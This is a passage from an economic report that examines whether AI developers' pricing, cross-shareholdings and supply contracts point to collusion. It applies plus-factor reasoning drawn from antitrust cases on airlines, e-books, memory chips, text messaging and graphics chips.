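Google runs Gemini on chips it designs itself, which makes it the obvious comparison for developers that use Nvidia's. But a memory shortage would raise costs for both, because Google's chips and Nvidia's need the same kind of high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An increase in Nvidia's markup would affect the two more differently, though still not perfectly so. Google also rents its chips to outsiders, and if they will pay more because Nvidia's have become expensive, Google gives up more rental income when it uses a chip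 for Gemini.

With enough data, an economist could build a cost index for each developer, weighting each input by how much of it the developer uses. The economist would then remove the part of each price change that the index explains and check whether the remainders still move together across developers. The weights should come from before the shock, since developers will switch away from whatever has become expensive. Contract dates also matter, because a developer that fixed its rental price for three years may not pay more until it renews, although it could still earn more by renting out spare capacity.

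List prices of closed models change too rarely for this to work well. Usage limits may be more informative. If OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their limits during a shortage of Nvidia chips while Google did not, the shortage would be a good explanation.

### Owning part of a rival

When a company that owns part of a rival raises its price, some of the customers it loses go to that rival, and it gets a share of the profit on them. This makes a higher price more attractive. If the company holds a share s of the rival and both products have the same price, the formula for independent pricing, 1/e, gains a term that depends on the diversion ratio D:

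margin = 1/e + s × D × (rival's margin)

With an elasticity of 3, a diversion ratio of 0.4 and a 14 per cent stake, the company's margin rises from 33 to about 35 per cent. To detect that difference at the earlier example's price of $10, an investigator would have to distinguish a cost of $6.67 from one of $6.48. If only 5 per cent of lost customers went to the rival, the margin would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point.

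Voting rights don't appear in the formula. Even a stake without votes gives Google a reason to price Gemini slightly higher. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so it has no matching reason to raise its own prices unless Google has some influence over its decisions.

Other payments can matter more than shareholdings. If a customer leaves Copilot for ChatGPT and spends $10 there, OpenAI owes Microsoft $2 of that revenue, before deducting any costs. The table applies this to the $10 example, with the rival's running cost held at $6.67.

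| What the company receives when its rival makes a $10 sale | Amount | Its own margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 33% |
| 14% of the profit | $0.47 | 35% |
| 27% of the profit | $0.90 | 37% |
| 20% of the revenue and 27% of the remaining profit | $2.36 | 43% |

The last row resembles Microsoft's position before the 2026 amendment, but the elasticity and the diversion ratio are still invented. The share of departing Copilot customers who switch to ChatGPT may well be far below 40 per cent.

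The revenue share also affects OpenAI's prices. A company that keeps 80 cents of each dollar sets its price as if its running costs were 25 per cent higher, which could make ChatGPT more expensive without any collusion. Once OpenAI is certain to reach the new cap, both effects disappear, because an extra sale no longer increases the total it owes. The 2026 amendment may therefore have strengthened competition in a way that ending exclusivity alone would not have.

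The same reasoning applies to computing that one developer sells to another. Jing worries that SpaceX might avoid competing directly with Anthropic to protect the income from its contract. SpaceX's incentive to do so depends on how Anthropic pays. If SpaceX earned $1 of profit on the computing behind every $10 Anthropic sale, the effect would be slightly larger than that of a 27 per cent stake. If Anthropic owes a fixed amount however many customers it has, SpaceX loses no contract income by competing for them.

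Nvidia has less reason to want high AI prices. It earns money by selling chips, and developers need fewer chips when high prices lead customers to use fewer tokens. Suppose Nvidia makes $2 of profit on the chips behind each $10 sale and owns 5 per cent of the developer. Its share of the developer's profit on that sale is only 17 cents, so it would lose far more from lower chip sales than it would gain from the developer's higher margin. Jing is more concerned that Nvidia might favour the companies it has invested in when chips are scarce, but acknowledges that no public evidence shows it has done so. That would reduce competition by weakening the excluded developers, but it wouldn't make rivals raise prices together.

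### Does a stake make collusion easier?

A stake in a rival can also change a firm's incentive to collude tacitly. Two equal firms with identical products each need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to keep colluding. If firm A owns a share s of firm B, it also receives that share of B's collusive profit, and its own threshold falls to (1 − s)/2. A 14 per cent stake lowers it to 0.43.

But B owns no part of A and still needs a discount factor of 0.50. Since either firm can end the collusion, A's stake makes it no easier to sustain. The economists David Gilo, Yossi Moshe and Yossi Spiegel examined larger groups of firms in 2006 and found that an increase in one firm's stake makes collusion easier only under fairly restrictive conditions, one of which is that every firm owns part of at least one rival. OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to own any part of each other or of Google, so the current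 stakes probably don't meet that condition.

Supply contracts may do more to sustain collusion. A developer that breaks an understanding about research could normally expect to keep much of the gain from a better model, even after its rivals retaliate. If it runs that model on a rival's computers, the rival might reduce that gain by slowing the service or refusing to renew the contract. Anthropic spreads its work over several suppliers, which limits how much any one of them could harm it. A group trying to keep computing capacity scarce would also probably not want SpaceX to rent out $45 billion of it.

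### Airlines and cereal

The largest dispute over ownership and competition concerns outside investors, such as fund managers, that hold shares in several rivals. In 2018 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu published a study of American airlines, many of which had the same large shareholders. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been with separate owners.

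Their measure added a term for shared ownership to the usual concentration index. For two firms, the extra term is twice the product of their market shares, multiplied by the weight that each firm puts on the other's profit. If that weight is 0.2 and each firm has 50 per cent of the market, the term is 1,000. If one firm grows to 80 per cent, the term falls to 640, although no investor has bought or sold any stock. Market shares and fares also affect each other, so the measure could be correlated with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership.

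In a 2022 reply, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone found that this was a serious problem. They traced the relationship to the market shares in the measure, not to the parts that reflected ownership and control. The results also depended on how the researchers treated shareholders of airlines in bankruptcy.

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson studied breakfast cereal by comparing two models of conduct rather than using the concentration index. In one, each manufacturer considered only its own profit. In the other, it also gave weight to the profits of rivals its shareholders had invested in. The first model fitted the data better. This is good evidence about cereal, where a manager may be unable to work out how much a higher price would benefit a fund's other holdings, and may have no reason to try.

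Like those funds, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. But they also negotiate supply contracts with both developers and may know a lot about their plans, so they could influence the developers in ways that an index fund could not. They also earn money from chips or computing, so they have a reason to prefer high usage. The studies of airlines and cereal therefore can't settle whether these investments soften competition in AI. aicentral argues that the stakes align the companies' incentives even without an agreement. The strength of that alignment depends on the percentage held, the diversion between products, and who sets the price, so it can't be inferred from the size of a stock-market gain.

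### Toys, e-books and the go-between

Toys "R" Us was the largest toy retailer in the United States in the early 1990s, when warehouse clubs began selling popular toys for less. It asked manufacturers not to sell the clubs the products it stocked. Each manufacturer wanted to sell to the clubs and feared that its rivals would win that business if it refused. Toys "R" Us therefore told each manufacturer that the others were making the same commitment, and passed on complaints when one broke it.

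The FTC ruled that at least seven manufacturers had conspired with each other, as well as making separate deals with Toys "R" Us. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2000. The most important evidence came from executives who testified that they had agreed because their competitors were doing so. The manufacturers had also abruptly given up a growing group of customers when they wanted to depend less on Toys "R" Us, which made little sense for any of them acting alone.

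The Apple e-books case followed a similar pattern. Amazon was selling many new e-books for $9.99, which publishers thought too low. In January 2010, shortly before the iPad launched, Apple signed contracts with five of the six largest publishers. The contracts let the publishers set retail prices, usually up to $12.99 or $14.99, and gave Apple 30 per cent of each sale. They also required each publisher to match any lower price elsewhere in Apple's shop, which gave it a strong reason to make Amazon accept the same system.

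Publishers would earn less per copy at first. Amazon had often paid them about $13 for a new e-book, but their 70 per cent share of a $12.99 sale was $9.09. A publisher that expected its rivals to stay with the old system would have had little reason to accept this. Apple kept the publishers informed about how many others had signed, and their chief executives telephoned one another repeatedly during the final negotiations. After the change, the five publishers' e-book prices rose by nearly a fifth on average, while those of Random House, which had not signed, hardly changed. A federal court found Apple liable in 2013, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2015.

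In both cases, investigators had evidence that the go-between told each firm what its rivals would do, and that the firms made a decision that would have been unattractive to a firm acting alone. Similar contracts would have been much weaker evidence, because a large retailer often offers everyone the same terms.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can learn confidential details from developers whose models they host. Amazon's opportunities to do so increased in April 2026, when OpenAI gained the right to sell through its cloud, where Anthropic was already selling Claude. A cloud provider might reasonably need to know both companies' launch dates to have enough computers ready. An investigator would search the provider's emails for signs that it told one developer about the other's date or price, then check whether the recipient changed its plans. No such message has become public.

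Economists should also examine contracts that stop a developer from charging less elsewhere. Such contracts would most closely resemble those in the e-books case if a cloud provider offered them to Anthropic and OpenAI, assured each that the other would accept, and both developers then raised their prices.

### The ChatGPT users' suit

In October 2025 Samuel Bryant and ten other current or former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California over a contract that required OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that Microsoft, whose Copilot competes with ChatGPT, deliberately limited OpenAI's supply of computing, raising prices and making ChatGPT slower and less capable. Because the contract was itself an agreement, the subscribers didn't need to infer one from parallel prices, but they did have to show that it harmed competition.

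The subscribers' main evidence is that some of OpenAI's token prices fell by 80 per cent in June 2025, when it started buying computing from Google. They call this a natural experiment. The timing is suggestive, but other explanations are at least as plausible. OpenAI may have cut the price of its o3 model from $10 to $2 per million input tokens to compete with Google, which was already selling Gemini 2.5 Pro for $1.25. OpenAI also said that it had made the software that runs o3 more efficient. New computing capacity might also take months to affect the cost of serving customers.

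The subscribers also allege that OpenAI's prices were 136 to 200 times those of competitors during the price war of early 2025. The lower figure matches the $75 that OpenAI charged for GPT-4.5 divided by the $0.55 that DeepSeek charged for R1. GPT-4.5 was exceptionally expensive, so the comparison is weak evidence about ChatGPT as a whole. A subscription cost about $20 a month before and after the change, so any overcharge would have to come through lower quality or tighter limits, which is possible but much harder to measure.

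Microsoft's incentives are another problem for the claim. If OpenAI paid it 20 per cent of revenue throughout, Microsoft lost $2 on every $10 sale ChatGPT lost for lack of computing power. If Copilot earned $3.33 on each customer it gained, about 60 per cent of the lost customers would have had to choose Copilot for Microsoft to break even. This calculation omits any price increase for the customers ChatGPT kept, which would make the strategy more profitable. It also omits Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and its profit on cloud services, which would make the strategy less profitable.

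In their motion to dismiss, Microsoft and OpenAI made a similar argument, calling the theory implausible and saying it "makes no economic sense", according to MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims* (2025). Miller's *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (2026) reported that Microsoft also argued at a hearing in April 2026 that any injury to subscribers was indirect and speculative. Microsoft asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to send the case to arbitration if he didn't dismiss it.

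In September, the judge refused to order arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* (Dreid, 2026). At this stage, a court decides whether the plaintiffs have stated a valid claim and hasn't yet weighed the evidence. The dismissal therefore doesn't establish that Microsoft kept OpenAI supplied with all the computing it needed, or that exclusivity had no effect on prices.

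### Did the deals pay for more competition?

Regulators have examined these partnerships but have not found that any broke competition law. The FTC study, which was not a lawsuit, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment. FTC staff warned about access to computing, the cost of changing cloud provider and the flow of sensitive information. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part. Jing, who worked on the study, says the investments came with commitments to spend money on the investor's cloud, which made it hard for smaller cloud companies to compete.

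The UK's Competition and Markets Authority considered the same three partnerships under its merger rules. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not meet the thresholds for a review. In November it decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control. These decisions determined only whether the authority could investigate the deals as mergers. They did not establish whether the investments weaken the incentive to compete, which can happen without any influence because a passive stake can give the investor less reason to keep its own prices low.

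Defenders of the deals can reasonably reply that Anthropic and OpenAI might never have become serious competitors without the money and computing. The two-seller market gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. If a third seller enters and all three price independently, the price falls from 1.47 to 1.37. If one of the established sellers paid for that entry in return for 14 per cent of the newcomer, the investor would charge about 1.39 and the other two would still charge about 1.37. Customers would lose a little from the investor's higher price but gain far more from the extra seller.

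The reply is much weaker if the newcomer could have raised the same money from investors that didn't compete with it. An investigator would want to know what other offers it had, and whether the investor demanded exclusivity that the financing didn't require. Anthropic took investment from both Amazon and Google and could still use both companies' clouds. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was much more restrictive, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) notes that the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models had helped Microsoft's cloud sales. OpenAI's chief revenue officer complained in an April 2026 memo that the partnership limited its ability to reach business customers. Microsoft's money may have been essential to OpenAI's early growth, but that doesn't justify every restriction that came with it, or show that OpenAI still needed to accept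 those restrictions in 2026.

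## Weighing parallel moves: lessons from technology cases

In the toy and e-book cases, firms made decisions that would have been unattractive to any firm acting alone. Such decisions are one kind of plus factor, the extra evidence courts need before they infer an agreement from parallel conduct. American judges have looked for plus factors in cases about telephone companies, memory chips, graphics chips and text messages. Their rulings show roughly how much evidence an investigator needs beyond matching prices.

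### What a plus factor has to prove

Firms can agree without exchanging promises. In *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 case about cinema prices, the US Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors because each knew of an invitation to join a common plan and then took part in the plan.

*Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) lists the plus factors that courts mention most often. Firms may have acted in ways that would have been against their own interests unless the others did the same, or that only a joint plan could explain. They may have created regular opportunities to talk, earned extraordinary profits, or given contrived reasons for suspicious behaviour. Judges rarely explain which factors matter most or how many a plaintiff needs.

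Plaintiffs usually have to pass two tests before a trial. First, their complaint must describe a plausible conspiracy. If it does, they can demand the firms' documents. Their evidence must then tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. The Supreme Court made both tests strict partly because firms that lose a private antitrust case must pay three times the damage they caused. Kovacic and colleagues suggest a more lenient standard when a government agency seeks only an order about future conduct, because a mistake would then do less harm.

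### Would the move have paid on its own?

Economists mainly ask whether a move would have been profitable if the firm's rivals hadn't followed. In the two-seller market from the start of the report, each seller earns 0.22 at the competitive price of 1.47. If seller A raises its price to 1.93 and B doesn't, A's profit falls to 0.12. If B follows, each earns 0.34. Raising the price therefore makes sense for A only if it expects B to follow.

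This is evidence against ordinary competition, but it doesn't establish an agreement. A loses about 0.11 in each period it waits for B and gains about 0.12 in each period after B follows. A patient seller would be willing to wait a few periods. B earns 0.37 by staying at 1.47, more than it would earn by following, but only until A gives up and cuts its price again. If B understands this, it may follow without any contact with A.

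Posner (2015), in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, confirmed that a firm may lawfully raise its price hoping its rivals will follow, as long as it hasn't communicated with them about it. The self-interest question is therefore more useful for telling competition from collusion than for telling tacit collusion from a cartel.

Timing can help with the second distinction. If A and B both move to 1.93 on the same day, neither risks a period of low profit. This might happen once by chance, but chance would be a much weaker explanation if the two firms repeatedly moved to the same new price on the same day.

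An investigator can ask the same question about a launch date. Suppose a finished model would earn its developer an extra $50 million a week, and the developer holds it back for three weeks until a rival is ready. The delay costs $150 million, but it could still be profitable without any coordination with the rival if engineers used the time to repair a fault that would have cost more than that. In that case, there should be a record of the repair. If nobody worked on the model during those weeks, the investigator would need to find another reason for the delay.

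### Ranking the plus factors

Kovacic and colleagues measure a plus factor's strength, S, by how many times more likely it is with a cartel than without one. If O stands for the odds against a cartel before anyone considers the factor, then

probability of a cartel = 1 / (1 + O/S)

They illustrate this with an initial probability of 25 per cent, which makes O equal to 3. Suppose market shares are stable in two-thirds of cartels and in a fifth of other markets. S is then 3.3, and finding stable shares raises the probability of a cartel to 53 per cent. Now suppose that firms tell their sales staff to put "price before volume" in 15 per cent of cartels but in only 0.1 per cent of other markets. S is then 150, and finding this instruction raises the probability to 98 per cent. Most cartels don't give the instruction, but it is very strong evidence when found, because a competing firm whose sales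 staff stopped chasing customers would soon lose them.

Some economists call the strongest signs of collusion "super plus factors". One is a firm's detailed knowledge of a rival's sales, which the rival would have no reason of its own to reveal. Another is a transaction between rivals with no independent business purpose. In the vitamins cartel, for example, Roche and BASF bought products from Rhône-Poulenc when it had sold less than its agreed share.

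Three more of these signs concern the market as a whole. Firms may hold back output while prices and profits are high, keep stable market shares despite spare capacity, or charge prices that a reliable model of competition can't explain. The last sign is joint behaviour that would normally require a dominant firm. If three companies each have a third of the market and all refuse to supply a small rival, any one of them could profit by supplying it, so their continued refusal suggests an agreement.

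The frequencies in the examples are hypothetical, and the results depend heavily on the one that is hardest to measure, which is how often competing firms behave as a cartel would. If firms put price before volume in one competitive market in a hundred, instead of one in a thousand, the probability of a cartel would be 83 per cent instead of 98. Past prosecutions can't be used to estimate this frequency because, as Kovacic and colleagues point out, they cover only cartels that were caught.

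A factor's strength as evidence also varies between industries. The machines that make linerboard, the flat outer layer of cardboard boxes, run day and night at a single speed, so producers' shares of output hardly change whether or not they collude.

Tacit collusion also depends on how buyers behave. Two petrol stations in a small town might reach the monopoly price without communicating, because drivers pay the posted price. Industrial buyers invite bids, play one supplier off against another and look for new suppliers when every bid is high. In the 1990s, only Roche and BASF made one form of vitamin A, yet they still needed an explicit agreement to raise its price to the monopoly level. Kovacic and colleagues conclude that a high price is much harder to sustain tacitly when buyers resist it.

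By the same reasoning, a high, stable price would be more suspicious in AI developers' contracts with large companies than in their $20 subscriptions. But most contract prices, unlike the subscription prices, are not public.

Resistance from buyers may also explain why cartels announce price increases early. A buyer that sees every supplier announce the same increase knows that its competitors will pay more too, so it has less reason to resist. About half of the vitamin cartel's announcements came well before the new price took effect, compared with 5 per cent in an earlier period when collusion was unlikely. Early announcements are weaker evidence of collusion in AI, where customers need notice to plan.

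### How the evidence adds up

Suppose 100 of 1,000 markets contain a cartel, and a screen catches 80 per cent of the cartels but wrongly flags 20 per cent of the competitive markets. The screen flags 80 cartels and 180 competitive markets, so a flagged market has only a 31 per cent chance of containing a cartel.

A second screen with the same accuracy can help a lot or not at all, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

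| Markets flagged so far | Cartels | Competitive markets | Probability of a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the first screen | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| By both, if their errors are unrelated | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| By both, if the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 64 | 90 | 42% |
| By both, if the second always agrees with the first | 80 | 180 | 31% |

In AI, a shortage of computing capacity could easily set off two screens at once. It would raise margins and freeze market shares, because no developer could serve many new customers. An economist who treated high margins and stable shares as independent evidence would count the same shortage twice. Likewise, if the initial 10 per cent already reflects the firms' matching prices, those prices can't count again as a plus factor.

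A negative result matters as much as a positive one, so if the first screen flags a market and an unrelated second screen clears it, the probability of collusion goes back to exactly 10 per cent.

The example also assumes that every market without a cartel is competitive. If 200 of the other 900 markets instead contained tacit collusion, and the screen flagged 80 per cent of those as well because prices look the same under a cartel and tacit collusion, it would flag 80 cartels, 160 cases of tacit collusion and 140 competitive markets. A flagged market would then have a 63 per cent chance of containing some kind of collusion, but only a 21 per cent chance of containing a cartel.

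The probability required depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kovacic and colleagues suggest roughly 90 per cent for a criminal conviction, which implies that convicting an innocent firm does nine times as much harm as acquitting a guilty one. A civil case needs just over 50 per cent. They think the FTC might sometimes act on less, and use 40 per cent as an example. Two screens with unrelated errors would meet the civil standard here, but it would take four to pass 90 per cent.

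Courts don't always combine evidence this way. Leslie (2021), in *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation*, criticises federal judges for dismissing each piece of circumstantial evidence because it can't prove the case alone. No single screen in the example would pass even the civil standard, so a judge using this method would reject all four. Leslie (2023), in *The Factor/Element Distinction in Antitrust Litigation*, adds that plaintiffs never have to prove any particular plus factor. Both points are sound, but a judge who weighs the evidence as a whole still has to ask how much of it comes from the same cause.

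### Memory chips and LCD panels

Between 1998 and 2002, makers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, coordinated the prices they charged large computer manufacturers. The US Justice Department began investigating in 2002, after Dell, Gateway and others complained. Micron, one of the memory makers, cooperated in return for leniency, under which the first cartel member to confess can avoid prosecution. Investigators therefore did not need to infer the cartel from prices. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty, and Samsung paid a $300 million fine. The European Commission later fined nine producers a total of €331 million.

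These fines don't measure the overcharge, which is the difference between what customers paid and what they would have paid under competition. Prices alone wouldn't have been a good guide to the conspiracy either, because memory prices fell steeply in 2001, while it was still going on. An investigator who assumed that prices always rise under a cartel might have cleared the industry that year.

Between 2001 and 2006, makers of LCD panels for computer screens and televisions held regular meetings in Taiwan, which they called "crystal meetings", where they discussed prices and production. Samsung took part and then applied for leniency. Several other companies pleaded guilty, but AU Optronics, a Taiwanese manufacturer, went to trial. In 2012 a jury convicted it and found that the conspirators had gained at least $500 million. That figure is a minimum because US law allows a fine of up to twice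 the gain, and prosecutors had to prove only enough gain to support the fine they wanted. Customers also sued, and Illston (2011), in *In re TFT-LCD (Flat Panel) Antitrust Litigation*, allowed part of Dell's case to go ahead.

Insiders were decisive in both investigations. Economists then used prices to work out how much harm the cartels had done, which is much easier once the members have admitted when they were colluding.

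Evidence of direct contact between rivals can also help plaintiffs who have no confession. In *In re Static Random Access Memory (SRAM) Antitrust Litigation* (2010), which concerned a different type of memory chip, the buyers had such evidence, and the court refused to rule for one manufacturer, Cypress, without a trial.

Leniency for informers may make future cartels harder to prove. Kovacic and colleagues expect firms that fear being reported to avoid secret meetings and coordinate in subtler ways, which would leave courts more dependent on circumstantial evidence.

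### Telephone companies that stayed at home

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused America's regional telephone companies of agreeing to obstruct new competitors and to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the complaint before the customers could see any internal documents. The Court required the customers to state enough facts to make a conspiracy plausible, partly because the cost of handing over documents can push even innocent companies to settle.

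The first accusation failed the self-interest test because each company had its own reason to resist newcomers in its territory, whatever its neighbours did. The second was harder to dismiss because the head of one company, Qwest, had said that entering a neighbour's territory might be a good way to make a quick dollar but wouldn't be right. If entry would have been profitable, staying out looks like a sacrifice.

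The Court still found an explanation that didn't require an agreement. These companies had been regional monopolies for decades, and each might have stayed in its own region because it expected its neighbours to do the same. To an economist this sounds a lot like tacit collusion. The case shows that plaintiffs can lose even when they identify a profitable opportunity that every firm declined.

Under the ruling, customers of AI developers would need a plausible case before a court let them see the developers' records, where the best evidence of an agreement would be. But a government agency can demand documents while it is still investigating.

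### Text messages at 20 cents

Customers who sued the four largest US mobile networks saw the companies' documents but still lost. In 2005 a single text message usually cost 5 cents and sometimes only 2. By late 2008 AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile had all raised the price to 20 cents through ten separate price increases, even though their costs had been falling. The four sold 90 per cent of the country's text messaging and belonged to the same trade association, whose leadership council had a stated aim of replacing competition with "co-opetition".

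An appeals court decided in 2010 that this was enough for a plausible case. After three years of searching through documents, the customers' main discovery was an email in which a T-Mobile manager called the company's latest price increase "colusive [sic] and opportunistic". Posner, writing for the same court in 2015, didn't think the email was evidence of an agreement, because the manager had no known contact with the other networks and could easily have meant tacit collusion. The manager had also written in an earlier email that T-Mobile didn't have to follow the others, which would be odd if the company were bound by a deal.

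The customers also argued that no network would have raised its price without an assurance from the others, because its users would have left. The networks had a good answer to this argument about self-interest. Sprint expected its increase from 10 to 15 cents a message to add 74 cents to the average monthly bill, and few people would change network over that amount. If an extra message costs almost nothing to carry, Sprint could also have lost a third of its pay-per-message business and still earned as much as before.

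Many of those who did mind the increase could buy a monthly bundle from the same network. T-Mobile made a profit of $8.09 a month on a customer who paid $9.99 for unlimited messages, so it was happy to see people switch. Most heavy users had already switched. The single-message price applied mainly to people who sent very few texts, whom Posner called "sleepers" because they didn't shop around.

The networks' prices and timing also suggested that they acted independently. T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint for most of the period, and AT&T waited several months to see whether the public would object to Sprint's increase before raising its own price. The most troubling evidence was probably an AT&T executive's statement to the head of the trade association that members tended to warn one another before doing "something major." But the price increases didn't come soon after the association's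 meetings, and nobody could show what the networks had told each other there.

Some of the networks' arguments were less convincing. Each had studied whether raising its price alone would be profitable, but Posner noted that members of a cartel might write such studies to disguise their collusion. He also doubted that the networks would take the legal risk of fixing a price that brought in a small and shrinking part of their income. This argument is weak on its own, because people sometimes break the law for small gains.

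Posner disagrees with Kovacic and colleagues about how much market data could ever prove in a case like this. Posner thought rigid market shares, for instance, would fit tacit collusion as well as an agreement. Kovacic and colleagues think the same pattern can be strong evidence of an agreement when buyers resist high prices and sellers have spare capacity. The text messaging case doesn't settle the disagreement, because the remaining customers hardly resisted high prices.

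AI subscribers who rarely reach their limits may resemble those customers. If several developers raised the price of a $20 plan to $22, each might expect to lose few of these subscribers, so the increases would be weak evidence of collusion. A single developer would find it harder to sustain the same 10% increase in API prices, at least among customers whose software can switch models automatically.

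### Memory chips for a second time

Years after the DRAM guilty pleas, buyers sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which had all belonged to the earlier cartel and by then made nearly all the world's DRAM. The buyers alleged that the three had agreed to restrain output in 2016 and 2017, while prices were rising, and relied partly on executives' public statements to investors about limiting supply. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2022), they alleged several plus factors as well as parallel conduct. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in March 2022, and the full court refused to reconsider it that May, according to *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers* (Simpson, 2022).

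This result seems to conflict with the ranking by Kovacic and colleagues, which treats cuts in output during a period of high prices as one of the strongest signs of a cartel. A firm that holds back then gives up easy profits. But a memory maker can have its own reasons to hold back, since a new plant costs billions of dollars, takes years to build, and may open just as prices collapse. The buyers' allegation was also mostly about slower growth in output, which is easier to justify than shutting down a working factory.

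The earlier cartel makes another one seem more likely, since these firms had shown they were willing to break the law. But the industry had also become more concentrated, and three producers might coordinate by watching one another, without the meetings and phone calls that ten had needed. The dismissal means that the complaint didn't contain enough to make an agreement plausible, which doesn't establish that the firms were competing.

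Public statements to investors are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Shareholders want to know how much a company plans to spend on new plants, but rivals can listen to the same earnings call. A statement is more suspicious if the company says its restraint depends on what its rivals do, because that condition is more useful to competitors than to investors.

### Graphics chips and matching launches

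The closest precedent for AI releases is the litigation over graphics chips, which are now also used to train AI models. In November 2006 the Justice Department sent subpoenas to Nvidia and to AMD, which had just bought Nvidia's main rival, ATI. The department had made no specific allegations, but private lawsuits followed, eventually 51 of them according to reports relayed by Channel Daily News.

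*Nvidia settles GPU antitrust class action case* (Smalley, 2008) reported the buyers' claim that Nvidia and ATI had fixed prices and "unlawfully colluded to coordinate new product introductions". Their evidence included emails between senior people at the two companies. One email mentioned "working more closely together", according to Infopackets' *Email Shows Evidence Of Nvidia Price-Fixing*. The phrase is ambiguous, since rivals can legitimately cooperate on technical standards or on promoting their industry, but direct contact between executives is still much better evidence of collusion than two similar launch dates.

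In *In re Graphics Processing Units Antitrust Litigation*, the federal judge applied the new *Twombly* standard four months after the Supreme Court announced it, granting part of the companies' request to dismiss the complaints and refusing the rest (Alsup, 2007). Law360's *Judge Certifies Limited Purchaser Class In GPU Case* reported that the judge later allowed only a limited group of buyers to sue together, turning down both the people who had bought through other sellers and a larger group of direct purchasers.

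That left mainly customers who had bought graphics cards from the two companies' own websites, a small part of the market. In September 2008 Nvidia agreed to settle. Slashdot's *Nvidia Settles GPU Price-Fixing Antitrust Case* (2008) put Nvidia's payment at $850,000, half of an expected $1.7 million fund. The Justice Department closed its investigation in October without bringing charges.

No court decided whether Nvidia and ATI had coordinated their launches. The settlement's small size is weak evidence that they hadn't, because the companies faced claims from so few buyers. Their decision to settle is even weaker evidence of coordination, since $850,000 was probably less than the cost of a trial.

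AI developers might find it harder to limit a case in this way. Most graphics cards reached their users through computer makers and shops, but subscribers and many API customers buy directly from the developer. Customers could still have paid very different prices, particularly those with negotiated discounts, so a court might again refuse to treat them as one group.

### The promise not to recruit

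Silicon Valley also offers a clear case of collusion over an input, in this case labor. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach one another's employees with job offers. The companies settled at once and promised to stop. Employees then sued, and in 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million. The suit covered about 64,000 people, so the settlement came to roughly $6,500 each before legal fees.

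The agreements fail the self-interest test because a company that stops calling its rivals' engineers loses a good way to recruit people who aren't looking for a job, while its own engineers still get calls. Stopping makes sense only if the rivals stop too. An economist looking at salaries would have struggled to notice them, because pay in the industry was high and rising.

Executives' emails proved the case. In 2007 Apple's Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple employee, and Google fired the recruiter. In another exchange Schmidt said he would rather share the no-call rules by word of mouth, to avoid leaving a paper trail.

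A promise not to recruit can be legitimate, as when two companies working on a joint project each want to be sure that the other won't hire away its team. The Justice Department objected to the technology companies' agreements because they covered employees who had nothing to do with any joint work. AI developers that rent computing from one another or test one another's models could have a good reason for a narrow promise, but one that covered every researcher would be very hard to defend. Even though many employees move between AI companies, an investigator couldn't rule out an agreement not to recruit, because it might cover only two of the companies or only calls from recruiters.

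### Plus factors among AI developers

The table applies these tests to AI prices and releases. The first seven rows are the super plus factors, and "absent" means that the public evidence suggests the factor is not present.

| Plus factor | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back output while prices and profits are high | Absent | Developers are buying far more computing capacity, and token prices fell in 2026 |
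| Stable shares despite spare capacity | Absent | Anthropic's share of spending among firms using both its tools and OpenAI's fell from three-quarters to half |
| Prices that a reliable model of competition can't explain | Unknown | Nobody outside the companies has good enough estimates of costs and demand |
| Detailed knowledge of a rival's confidential business | Unknown | Cloud providers and evaluators hold such information, but no public evidence shows that they passed it on |
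| Transactions between rivals with no business purpose | Unknown | Developers have an obvious use for the computing they buy from rivals, but the full terms are private |
| Sales staff told to put price before volume | Unknown | Sales targets and bonuses are private |
| Joint exclusion of smaller rivals | Unknown | Three developers share information about copying, but each may decide for itself which customers to refuse |
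| Price increases that pay only if rivals follow | Absent | Google's increase ended a launch discount, and Anthropic cancelled its own |
| Sudden adoption of the same pricing structure | Absent | Charges for cached text and usage limits still differ |
| Prices that stay put while costs fall | Present, but weak | Closed models usually keep their launch price, though each developer has its own reasons for this |
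| Regular opportunities to talk | Present, but weak | The Frontier Model Forum brings the main developers together for safety work |
| Holding back a finished model with no reason of its own | Unknown | Only internal calendars would show when a model was ready |
| Launch dates set with private knowledge of a rival's plans | Unknown | Some launches coincided, but plans also leak |

Matching prices such as $10/$50 are missing from the table because they are the parallel conduct that the plus factors are supposed to explain.

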